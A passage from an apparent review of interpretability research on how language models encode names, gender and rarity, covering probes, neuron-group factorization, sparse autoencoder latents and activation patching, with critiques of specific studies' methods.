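In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) built a direction of this kind for the instruction-tuned models Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi-3.5 and the base model OLMo. They started with nine pairs of words, such as *she* and *he* or *mother* and *father*, and deliberately left out Mary and John, which were on the original list.

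For each word, they took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia. They also swapped the two words of each pair in these sentences, which gave every word 6,000 contexts, and averaged each word's hidden states over its contexts. They then subtracted the midpoint of each pair, which left only the differences between female and male words. For the gender direction g, they used principal component analysis to find the line along which these differences vary most.

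The line accounts for 32% to 42% of the variation, depending on the model. For pairs of unrelated words, such as *book* and *vase*, the figure in Llama was 18%. The gendered pairs therefore differ partly in a shared way.

The 470 names came from U.S. records and ranged from almost always male to almost always female. Their bearers belonged to four racial or ethnic groups. An and colleagues put each name into the same 240 Wikipedia sentences and averaged its hidden states to get a vector n. The name's gender score is n · g, and a higher score means a more female name.

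To check the direction, they trained classifiers to predict whether most of a name's bearers are women. One classifier received the full hidden state, another only the gender score, and a third only the score along a direction derived from unrelated words. They trained each on 70% of the names and tested it on the rest. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression in percent, averaged over five random splits.

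| Model | Full hidden state | Gender direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 75.5 | 75.2 | 47.1 |
| Mistral (7B) | 74.0 | 67.8 | 55.2 |
| OLMo (7B) | 76.6 | 80.6 | 56.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65.7 | 70.6 | 55.6 |

Of the 470 names, 255 belong mostly to women, so always guessing "female" would be right 54% of the time. The gender direction clearly does better than this, while the random directions do little or no better. The accuracies look modest partly because the list includes ambiguous names such as Ivory, which counts as female because 59% of its bearers are women.

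In OLMo and Phi, the hidden state's projection onto the gender direction, a single number, predicts gender better than the full hidden state, which has thousands of numbers. This can happen because the classifier that uses the full hidden state has only 329 training names and can fit accidental patterns in them. The gender direction was also built without any names, so unlike an ordinary probe, it can't have learned a rule about names ending in *a*.

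The direction still misses much of what the models associate with names, and in Mistral it evidently captures little of the gender association. An and colleagues also asked each model directly whether a person with a given name was male or female. In Mistral, the probability of "female" correlated at 0.91 with the share of women among the name's bearers, whereas the gender score correlated at only 0.40. In Llama, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.65.

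### How an occupation shifts the score

The score also depends on what the text says about the person. An and colleagues used prompts like "Jody is a nurse. Is Jody male or female?" with all 470 names and 28 occupations. They compared the hidden states at the first and second mentions of the name. Only the second can reflect the occupation, because it comes after it.

In all four models, the second mention's score shifted toward female for occupations held mostly by women and toward male for those held mostly by men. The probability of the answer "female" moved in the same direction. Ambiguous names shifted more than strongly gendered ones, except in OLMo. The baseline was a version with "person" in place of the occupation. It was needed because the second mention also differs from the first in position and surrounding words.

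If a probe classifies Jody's hidden state as female in a story about nursing, the stereotype that nurses are women may be responsible rather than the name. Averaging the hidden state over neutral sentences measures what the name itself contributes, but the model answers questions about the story using the hidden state as shifted by that story.

### Nurses and physicians

An and colleagues next tested whether the gender score predicts biased answers. They used online biographies from 28 occupations, with names and gendered pronouns removed. For each occupation, they took 135 biographies of women and 135 of men, inserted each of the 470 names into each biography, and asked the model for the person's occupation. This required about 3.55 million prompts per model.

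One biography describes a nutrition coach who specialises in intuitive eating and sports nutrition. Llama answered "personal trainer" when the coach was called Duc, Hunter or Dakota, and "dietitian", the correct answer, for Ivory, Laquinta and Bonnie.

The output measure comes from An's dissertation. For each occupation, it is the correlation between how female a name is in U.S. records and how often the model gives the right answer. The internal measure is the rank correlation between the name's gender score, read at its last mention in the prompt, and the probability of the correct occupation.

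| Occupation | Women in the biographies | Llama: output | Llama: internal | Mistral: output | Mistral: internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 93% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Nurse | 91% | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Paralegal | 85% | 0.42 | −0.04 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Physician | 49% | −0.14 | −0.34 | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Professor | 45% | 0.04 | −0.50 | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| Pastor | 24% | −0.55 | −0.65 | −0.70 | −0.18 |
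| Surgeon | 15% | −0.25 | 0.16 | −0.29 | 0.04 |

Llama is much better at recognising nurses when they have women's names, yet the gender score hardly predicts the probability of "nurse". Someone who checked only the internal measure would miss one of the model's strongest biases. For physicians, the internal measure of −0.34 suggests a bias towards men, but the output correlation is only −0.14, so An and colleagues count this as a false positive. In Mistral, by contrast, both measures indicate a bias towards women for nurses and towards men for physicians.

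Across all 28 occupations, the correlation between the two measures was 0.61 for Llama, 0.76 for Mistral, 0.86 for OLMo and 0.90 for Phi. These figures are imprecise because there are so few occupations. A 95% interval around Llama's 0.61 runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

The correlations also overstate how much can be learned from the hidden states. The internal measure includes the probability that the model gives the correct occupation, and the output measure depends on the same probabilities. The gender score is also correlated with the records used in the output measure. The two measures would therefore be somewhat correlated even if the model never used the gender direction to choose an occupation. Because the internal measure requires running the model on every biography, it can't replace a test of the outputs.

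The errors may have several causes. A name can raise the probability of "nurse" without making it the most probable answer, and the output measure counts only the most probable one. The name may also influence the answer through its earlier mentions in the biography, or through gender information outside the direction.

### Internal and output bias in other fine-tuned models

Comparisons between models have found an even weaker connection. They test whether a model with more bias in its embeddings than another also has more bias in its answers, which is a different question from the one about nurses and physicians. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues measured bias in the embeddings and applications of hundreds of trained models. According to *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), they found no reliable correlation that held across settings.

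The correlation seems to depend on how the model is adapted. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews studies that found weak or negligible correlations after fine-tuning, and others that found stronger ones when the model was adapted through prompts or wrote summaries. Task fine-tuning could weaken the correlation because it trains a new output layer, which may rely on different parts of the hidden state from those an embedding test measures.

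Mismatched measures may also explain low correlations between internal and output tests of bias. Internal tests often use lists of words, while output tests use whole tasks with other words and other definitions of bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that this mismatch could hide a real connection. It applied the same measures to pretrained models before and after adapting them through prompts, and found that biases can carry over. A low correlation between poorly matched tests is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal associations don't affect its output.

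### Readable information that doesn't change the answer

An experiment on mortgage decisions makes the internal and output measures more directly comparable by taking both from the same prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave the instruction-tuned model Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications. The applications in each pair had the same income, credit score and other financial details, but one had a White-associated name and the other a Black-associated name.

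The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It decided differently in only 22 pairs, approving the White-named applicant in 12 and the Black-named applicant in 10.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the hidden states at the final token, where the model produces its decision. For each layer, they subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference rose from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

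They describe this rise as amplification of a racial signal. But the difference was about 1% of the size of the hidden states at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of the growth between those layers comes from the hidden states getting larger overall.

With only 15 names per group, the average could also reflect peculiarities of individual names. As a control, the researchers paired White names with other White names and Black names with other Black names. The average difference within these pairs was much smaller, even relative to the size of the hidden states. So the model appears to carry information about a name's racial association to the position where it makes its decision, without any measurable effect on approval rates.

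The information can still be harmful, since adding a strongly magnified copy of the difference in the middle layers reversed decisions. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) concludes that a model's bias depends on how it uses racial associations in a particular task, not on whether it contains them.

Tripathy and Buckmann credit instruction tuning with suppressing the effect of race. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the version of Gemma without instruction tuning approved every application and so offers no useful comparison.

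### Reading facts about a person from the name

In one line of work, the information a probe can read from a name does closely predict how a fine-tuned model performs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six facts: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose the facts at random, except for the place of work, which followed from the employer. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of these people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

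With one biography per person, the model learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly.

The first type of probe reads the last layer at six positions in a biography, each just before a new fact. In the model trained on one biography per person, accuracy in predicting the employer stayed at around 2% until the position directly before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, accuracy was 99.9% at the first position, after the name but before any of the facts.

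Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the first model had learned a fixed sequence, in which the employer follows from the birth date, city and university together, and that only the second had linked the employer to the name. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" gives just the name, so only the second model could answer it.

The second type of probe reads the hidden state after an input that contains only the full name. Across many versions of the training data, its accuracy closely followed the model's question-answering accuracy after fine-tuning. When the probe could not read a fact from the name, fine-tuning on questions did not enable the model to answer questions about that fact.

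These probes have an unusually good built-in control because the facts are random, so neither the spelling of a name nor its ethnic association can reveal the employer. If a probe correctly predicts the employer for people outside its own training set, it must be using information the language model has stored.

The probes also train a small change to the embedding table, with about 102,000 parameters in the first type and 816,000 in the second, so they aren't strictly linear. This extra flexibility can't explain their success, because the same probes fail on the model trained on single biographies.

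Accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8% when the training text also included 100,000 other people with five varied biographies each. How well a model stores facts about little-known people thus depends partly on what it has read about well-known ones. Something similar could be true of rare and common first names, but these experiments concern facts about individuals, not what a first name suggests about the person who has it.

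A BERT-like version of the model did much worse. It learned to link a fact to the name mainly when the fact was a single word or consisted of independent words, such as the month, day and year of a birth date. Findings about what GPT-2 stores at a name may therefore not apply to BERT or RoBERTa.

### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing from the model. The model trained on one biography per person could reproduce each person's employer in the original biography, so its weights contained that information, but the probe couldn't recover it from the name's hidden state.

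The kind of text can matter as well as the position. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), two versions of Llama-3.2-3B learned facts about 10,000 invented people. The version trained on biographies first and then on questions correctly answered 35.9% of questions about new people, while the version trained on both together answered 74.7%.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe on hidden states from questions and applied it to hidden states from full biographies. The probe lost much more accuracy in the model trained in two stages than in the model trained on both kinds of text together. When they replaced the full biography with a single sentence stating the fact, the loss was below ten percentage points. A gender probe trained on Wikipedia sentences could similarly fail on Social IQa questions, even if the fine-tuned model still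 represents gender there.

Hidden states can also hold information that no linear probe can read. Suppose they have two entries, and the names in one group are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while those in the other are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the groups, but the product of the two entries is 1 for the first group and −1 for the second, a rule that a small neural network could learn.

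Running such a network alongside the linear probe is therefore a sensible check, provided it has its own random-label control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this for models trained on formal problems such as parity. The network found no additional information where the linear probe had failed.

A probe may also fail because the test is too small or the labels are too weak. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) analyse this case using the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When every sentence contained a word such as "man" or "woman", the AUC was about 1 in all six of their models, including GPT-2 and BERT. It dropped sharply when most sentences contained no such word.

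Suppose a share α of the examples carries a clear signal and the rest carries none. Even a perfect probe has to guess when neither member of a pair carries the signal, which happens with probability (1 − α)². The highest possible value is then

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

With α = 0.3, this comes to 0.755. Hai and Li used explicit group words, but a list of names has a similar problem if many of the names are ambiguous or unfamiliar to the model.

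The number of test names sets another limit. For a probe that has learned nothing, with n₁ and n₂ test examples in the two groups, the standard deviation of the AUC is

σ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

With 15 male and 15 female test names, σ is 0.107, so the AUC has to reach about 0.68 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. With 70 of each, 0.58 is enough. Putting the same 30 names into more sentences makes each name's average more precise but doesn't add names. The number of names is a serious constraint for groups in which researchers struggle to find them, such as the 7 Asian male names with three tokens in An and Rudinger's study. Hai and Li would call a failed probe on a group that small "underpowered" rather than treat it as evidence that the model is unbiased.

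## Recording which neurons respond to names

Recording neuron activations needs no labels, whereas a probe can find only a property that the researcher has chosen and labelled in advance. But the large number of neurons makes the recordings difficult to analyse. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons, with 3,072 in each of 12 layers, so Jeoung and colleagues used a method that groups neurons that fire together.

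### Non-negative matrix factorization

The method is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). It starts from a table Y with one row per neuron, one column per token and no entry below zero, and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables:

Y ≈ WA

W has one column per group and gives the strength of each neuron's membership in it. A has one row per group and gives the group's activity at each token. The researcher chooses the number of groups, and an algorithm then adjusts W and A to make the squared differences between Y and WA as small as it can. No entry of W or A may be negative, so the groups' contributions can add up but never cancel. This constraint often produces groups that a person can recognise.

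Suppose a tokenizer keeps Mary whole and splits Andrine into *Andr* and *ine*, and that four neurons have these activations:

| | Mary | Andr | ine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. The first has activity (2, 0, 0) and contains neuron 1 with strength 1 and neuron 2 with strength 2. The second has activity (0, 3, 1) and contains neurons 3 and 4, each with strength 1. The best fit with one group would account for half of the table's sum of squares (20 of 40). Adding groups never makes the best fit worse, so the fit alone does not determine how many groups to use.

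The first group may respond to common names and the second to rare names. But Mary is also the only whole word in the table, so neurons 3 and 4 may instead respond to word pieces in any word. NMF finds the same two groups in the original table under either explanation, but two more columns would help to decide. If neurons 3 and 4 also fire on the *ine* of "marine", they probably respond to the piece. If they don't, but fire on a rare name that the tokenizer keeps whole, rarity becomes the better explanation.

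### The groups in fine-tuned GPT-2

Jeoung and colleagues analysed GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Social IQa. For each token, they recorded the feed-forward values in every layer and stacked them into one column. They applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to the resulting table and coloured the tokens of eight names according to which groups were active. The names included four common ones (Mary, Elizabeth, James and Robert) and four rare ones (Andrine, Leuven, Navajo and Windfield).

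Jeoung and colleagues observed that the tokenizer splits the rare names into two or more tokens, and that these names do not activate the same groups of neurons as the common names. The splitting could explain the difference in activation. However, all four common names are single tokens and all four rare ones are split, so these examples can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of splitting.

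Another problem is that the rare names have other meanings. Neurons that respond to places or peoples could fire on *Leuven* and *Navajo*, and neurons that respond to weather could fire on *Wind*, regardless of how common these words are as first names.

Eight names is also a very small sample. A random split into two groups of four would put all the common names together 1 time in 35, so a clean separation is only modest evidence, even without considering how the researchers picked the examples. Jeoung and colleagues don't report how well the neuron groups separate the full lists of 200 names, or how many neuron groups they used. Their algorithm returns only each group's activity at each token, the equivalent of A. Without W, readers can't tell which neurons belong to a group or whether those neurons are in early or late layers.

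Jeoung and colleagues present the analysis as a description of the model's internal behaviour that may be related to the divergent answers for rare names, and they state that it doesn't explain why those answers diverge. They are right to be cautious, because they didn't switch off any group of neurons to see whether the answers changed. As with the similarity curves, they also show no results for GPT-2 before fine-tuning.

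A stronger version would use several hundred single-token names of different frequencies. The researcher would use half of the names to find the groups of neurons, then test whether the activity of those groups distinguishes frequent from rare names in the other half. Including single-token nouns of the same frequencies would show whether any difference is specific to names.

### What happens to negative values

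NMF doesn't accept negative entries, but neural networks routinely produce them. Barez and colleagues consider classical NMF unsuitable for activations because the preprocessing that removes negative values may distort the data. Jeoung and colleagues' algorithm passes the recorded values directly to NMF, with no mention of such preprocessing. The negative values must have been removed or changed somehow, and how much this matters depends on which values they recorded.

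The paper's text refers to the activations of neurons, which would be the long middle vector of the feed-forward part. GPT-2's nonlinear function never returns anything below about −0.17, while its positive values can be many times larger, so replacing the negative values with zero would lose little. However, the algorithm as printed records the output of the feed-forward part. Taken literally, this is the vector after multiplication by W₂. In the smallest GPT-2, this vector has only 768 entries per layer. Each entry is a weighted sum over all 3,072 neurons and can be strongly negative. The groups would then not consist of neurons, and removing the negative values could discard much of the information.

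Suppose one such entry is 3 for Mary and −3 for Andrine. If the researcher replaces negative values with zero, the entry seems to respond to Mary but not to Andrine. If the researcher uses absolute values, it seems to respond equally to both. The conclusion that rare names activate different groups could depend on this choice.

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization avoids the problem by allowing negative entries in W while keeping A non-negative. A group can then include some neurons whose activations rise while those of others fall. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the middle vector of the feed-forward part. The algorithm alternates between calculating the best W for the current A and rescaling the entries of A in a way that can't make them negative. Barez and colleagues report that this method has performed comparably to the most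 popular alternative, the sparse autoencoder, in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons are still scarce. The method would be the natural choice for repeating the analysis of names.

### Single neurons or groups

Researchers turned to combinations of neurons because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Early results for language models seemed to fit this explanation. In a 2023 study of a small model, a human rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the median neuron represented, and an OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its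 most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He argued that the late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to interpret because of problems with its architecture and with the tools of the time. Each neuron has two "poles", its positive activations and its negative activations. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

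These percentages depend on what counts as a single function. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that also responds, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected to him, which researchers could count as one function or several. Cammarata also describes neurons that respond first to a spelling and later to a meaning. One of them first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If neurons for names develop in the same way, it may not always be clear whether a neuron responds to a word piece or to a kind of name.

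Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and some researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

Goodfire followed it with more systematic measurements. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters. They set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at each token, leaving out a component that is always active, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated, although some mixed several. Using descriptions of neurons written by AI agents, another model could tell passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

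The result doesn't carry over easily to GPT-2. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons each of 23 open models needed per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 21.5% for the largest model and 37.9% for the smallest. The smallest model tested had 270 million parameters, about twice as many as the smallest GPT-2. If the trend holds for smaller models, a name in GPT-2 involves a large share of the neurons, and a display of the few most active ones would leave out many of the neurons that matter. Larger models pose a different difficulty because they need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

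In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described with no more neurons than sparse autoencoder features. This weakens the case for replacing neurons with learned features before analysis, though it doesn't show that every neuron has a simple meaning.

Work from Anthropic shifts attention from what activates a neuron to what the neuron contributes. In the formula for the feed-forward part, neuron i adds

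aᵢ wᵢ

to the hidden state, where aᵢ is its activation and wᵢ is column i of W₂. The activation changes from token to token, but the vector wᵢ is fixed. A neuron can therefore fire in very different contexts and still contribute the same thing each time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

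In one of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) promotes the token *John* both when the prompt is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judging by the activating texts alone, the neuron seems to mix hacking with the Bible, and an automatic description based on such texts doesn't mention John. The neuron promotes the name through negative activations, which add the reverse of its vector w. An analysis that replaced negative values with zero would therefore delete the part that produces the name.

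Jeoung and colleagues recorded only activations, so finding different active neurons for Mary and Andrine doesn't imply that the names affect later layers differently. Two neurons with nearly the same output vector could respond to one name each and have the same effect. A single neuron that is active on both names can also make different words more likely for each, if its activation is positive for one and negative for the other. To compare the names' effects, a researcher would have to add up aᵢwᵢ, the activation times the output vector, over the neurons active on each name and compare the sums.

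A neuron's description can be uncertain. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model components, lists a GPT-2 neuron that one user describes as responding to the last token of a first name, especially the *en* in Doreen. Other descriptions of the same neuron are "vowels towards the end of words" and names of people, often their last names. If the vowel description is right, the neuron isn't specific to names. Even if the first-name description is right, the neuron would respond differently to Andrine and Mary because splitting a name creates a token that activates it, which has little to do with the people who have these names.

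### Features for known and unknown entities

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's hidden states as combinations of a few recognisable features. It first turns a hidden state h into a much longer vector a, and then reconstructs h from it:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training minimises

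‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in a)

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the hidden state with as few active entries as possible. Each entry of a is called a latent, and its column in W_dec is a direction in the space of hidden states. A latent plays a similar role to a neuron but isn't part of the original model.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used latents to find out whether a model registers that it has facts about a person or thing. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the cases in between. For each latent, they looked at the hidden state of the entity's last token and calculated

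separation = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

with the opposite sign for latents that mark known entities. A latent that fires on 90% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. To find general latents, they ranked each one by its lowest score among the four types of entity, and excluded any that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

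The best latents separated known from unknown entities well across all four types. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, separation increased up to about layer 9 and then levelled off. The known-entity latent fired on "Michael Jordan", while the unknown-entity latent fired on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Wilson Brown", an invented player.

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect the answers. They asked the instruction-tuned version of the model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, although the autoencoders came from the base version. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the hidden states made the model decline to answer almost every time. Changing the weights so that they could no longer add that direction to the hidden states made the model decline much less often, so it invented more answers. The second test is more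 natural, because the vectors added in the first were about twice the length of a typical hidden state at those layers. Results for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and for Llama 3.1 were similar but weaker.

The directions also change how later positions use the name. Some attention heads in the upper layers move facts from an entity's last token to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities. Instruction tuning thus appears to have connected a distinction learned in pretraining to a new behaviour, declining to answer.

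The examples show that a name's rarity doesn't determine whether the latents treat an entity as known. Wilson and Brown are both ordinary names, but the unknown-entity latent fires because the model has no facts about a player called Wilson Brown. The known-entity latent fires on LeBron James, even though LeBron is an unusual first name. The latents respond to familiarity with a particular person, and neither Mary nor Andrine refers to a particular person in Social IQa, so both might count as unknown.

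Even if the unknown-entity latent did fire more on Andrine, that would not obviously explain the scatter that Jeoung and colleagues found. If later positions give less weight to a rare name, the answer should depend less on which name it is, so answers should vary less across rare names than across common ones. Jeoung and colleagues found the opposite. The scatter might still arise if the model needs the name to keep track of who did what and does so less reliably when the name gets little weight.

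Ferrando and colleagues found another latent that may be more relevant, in an instruction-tuned version of the first-generation Gemma, at a position just before the answer. It distinguishes correct from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73, and in ordinary text it fires on statements that something is undisclosed or under investigation. If rare names make a model less certain, such a latent should be more active when a Social IQa question names Andrine than when the same question names Mary. This test would look at the position that determines the answer, whereas the NMF groups describe only the name's own tokens.

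### Neurons that fine-tuning changes

To find out whether fine-tuning contributes to name sensitivity, researchers would have to identify which neurons it changed and how. Kim and Choi (2026) did this in *A balloon effect* while studying how a model's preference for an animal can pass to another model through lists of numbers. The "names" in their paper are words for animals, such as *chub* or *quoll*, not people's names, so the results are not direct evidence about names like Alice and James. The method could still be useful.

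Kim and Choi fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to give a certain animal as their favourite. For comparison, they trained neutral models in the same way. When the fine-tuned models wrote numbers, the token whose score had risen most (out of about 150,000 in Qwen) was usually the first piece of the word for that animal, such as *ch* for chub.

They traced much of this to the output vectors of neurons in the late layers. Fine-tuning had turned each neuron's vector wᵢ towards the direction that raises *ch*, and had turned it further the more active the neuron was in the training sentence about a favourite animal. In simplified form, if e is the direction that raises *ch*, the change is

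Δwᵢ ∝ aᵢ(training) × e

In a new context, the neurons together then add

Σ aᵢ(new) Δwᵢ ∝ [Σ aᵢ(new) aᵢ(training)] × e

The effect depends on how similar the activations in the new context are to those in training. If three neurons had activations of 2, 1 and 0 in training and have 1, 1 and 3 now, the products of each neuron's two activations add up to 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. If the new activations were 0, 0 and 3, the sum would be zero and *ch* would get no extra push.

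Most contexts share enough activity with the training sentence to show some effect. After "The capital of France is", the log-probability of the animal's first token rose by 2.7, making it about 15 times as probable. Similarity to the training sentence predicted the order of the effects in 29 new contexts, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 for the two models. When Kim and Choi restored the original output weights in the last six layers, 39% to 71% of the effect disappeared, depending on the format the model was writing in.

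The same activation pattern triggers the effect for every animal, and only the output vectors differ. Recording only the activations, as Jeoung and colleagues did, could therefore miss the difference between a model trained to prefer chubs and one trained to prefer quolls. Work on other fine-tuned models also supports comparing neurons before and after training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) made this comparison for models with deliberately trained hidden behaviours and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons learned in pretraining. The two findings are compatible if neurons keep responding to the same inputs while fine-tuning adjusts their output vectors.

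Fine-tuning on Social IQa probably doesn't create the same kind of memory, because GPT-2 receives Alice's name as input and learns only to choose an answer, whereas Kim and Choi's models had to produce the animal's word. One could still follow the same steps by comparing each neuron's output vector in GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning, restoring the pretrained vectors in the late layers while keeping the trained output layer, and recalculating agreement for each list of names. Restoring the weights would probably also lower accuracy, so the useful measure is the gap in agreement between common and rare names. If that gap stayed the same, the changes to those vectors probably wouldn't be the source of the scatter.

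## Swapping activations and switching off neurons and attention heads

Jeoung and colleagues recorded which neurons respond to names but did not change them, so their results can't show whether those neurons contribute to name sensitivity. Activation patching and ablation can show this. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), patching tests whether a component is sufficient to change the output, and ablation tests whether the component is necessary for the output.

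### Patching between two names

A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the name, Alice in one and James in the other, and saves the activations from the James run. The researcher then runs the Alice prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one place, such as the feed-forward output of layer 5 at the name, with the one saved from the James run. The model computes everything after that place as usual, so any change from the original Alice output comes from this one replacement.

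Researchers usually measure the output as a difference between logits, the scores a model gives to possible answers before it converts them into probabilities. Suppose the logit of the correct answer minus that of its closest rival is 2.0 with Alice, −1.0 with James and 0.5 after patching. Then

recovery = (0.5 − 2.0) / (−1.0 − 2.0) = 0.5

The patch reproduces half of the difference between the names. The answer stays correct because 0.5 is still above zero, so someone who counted only changed answers would miss the effect.

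Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, use a formula that stays stable even when the two inputs give nearly the same output:

effect = (M_patched − M_original) / √[1 + (M_other − M_original)²]

If the outputs for two names differ by only 0.02 and a patch moves the output by 0.05, the ordinary recovery is 2.5, but this effect measure is 0.05. The disadvantage is that the result is no longer a simple share of the difference, since a patch that reproduces a full difference of 1 scores only 0.71.

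The choice of the second name determines what patching can find. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task", and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixes the pairs of prompts in advance to keep results comparable. Replacing Alice with James traces the effect of gender, and replacing Alice with Andrine traces the effect of rarity, but both pairs also differ in other ways. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), an audit of discrimination by language models acting as agents, raters recognised the intended race of every name, but the names also differed in the social class they suggested, how familiar they were and whether their bearers seemed native-born. An activation copied from one name to another can carry information about all of these properties.

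### The origin in causal mediation analysis

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of experiment to the study of gender bias in language models. They gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". The ratio was 0.14, and it rose to 13.1 when they replaced "nurse" with "man". They then left "nurse" in the text and gave selected neurons the values they would have had with "man". The resulting change in the ratio is Pearl's natural indirect effect through those neurons. Because the neurons are part of the model, unlike the pronouns in Jeoung and colleagues' study, this effect describes an internal process.

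In the smallest GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. The first six heads the selection procedure picked were in layers 4 and 5. The neurons with the strongest effects were in the embedding layer and the first layer after it.

These models were only pretrained. *What Changed?* (2022) repeated the analysis on versions of GPT-2 that had been fine-tuned or trained against bias. The effects of neurons were again concentrated in the first two layers, and fine-tuning changed the neurons there most. But the most influential attention heads were in different layers in different models. Pandere and colleagues found much more overlap between heads before and after instruction tuning, but they studied facts in larger models. A head that matters for gender in pretrained GPT-2 may therefore have a different role after fine-tuning on Social IQa.

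### Names with different numbers of tokens

Patching copies an activation from a position in one prompt to a position in another. If the tokenizer keeps Alice and James as one token each, every later word has the same position in both prompts. If Emilee replaces Emily and is split into *Emi* and *lee*, everything after the name moves one position to the right. Copying position by position would then put the vector for *lee* where the Emily prompt has the word after the name.

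Most researchers avoid the problem by choosing which words to include. Vig and colleagues left out professions that the tokenizer splits. Chen and colleagues replaced "moms" with "mothers" because "moms" is two tokens and "parents" is one. When they found no suitable replacement, they added filler tokens. However, a patching study restricted to single-token names would miss most names associated with Black women.

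Another option is to match positions by role, copying activations from the last token of one name to the last token of the other. By the middle layers, the last token has usually picked up information from the earlier ones. But if *Emi* stays in the prompt, later positions can still use information from it, so the patched run mixes two names.

A researcher can also patch at positions after the name, where both prompts have the same words. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patched positions in the model's response because the prompts differed in length. The patches recovered only 11% to 19% of the difference between outputs. Recovery this low can mean that the patches covered too few positions, or that much of the information reaches the output by another route.

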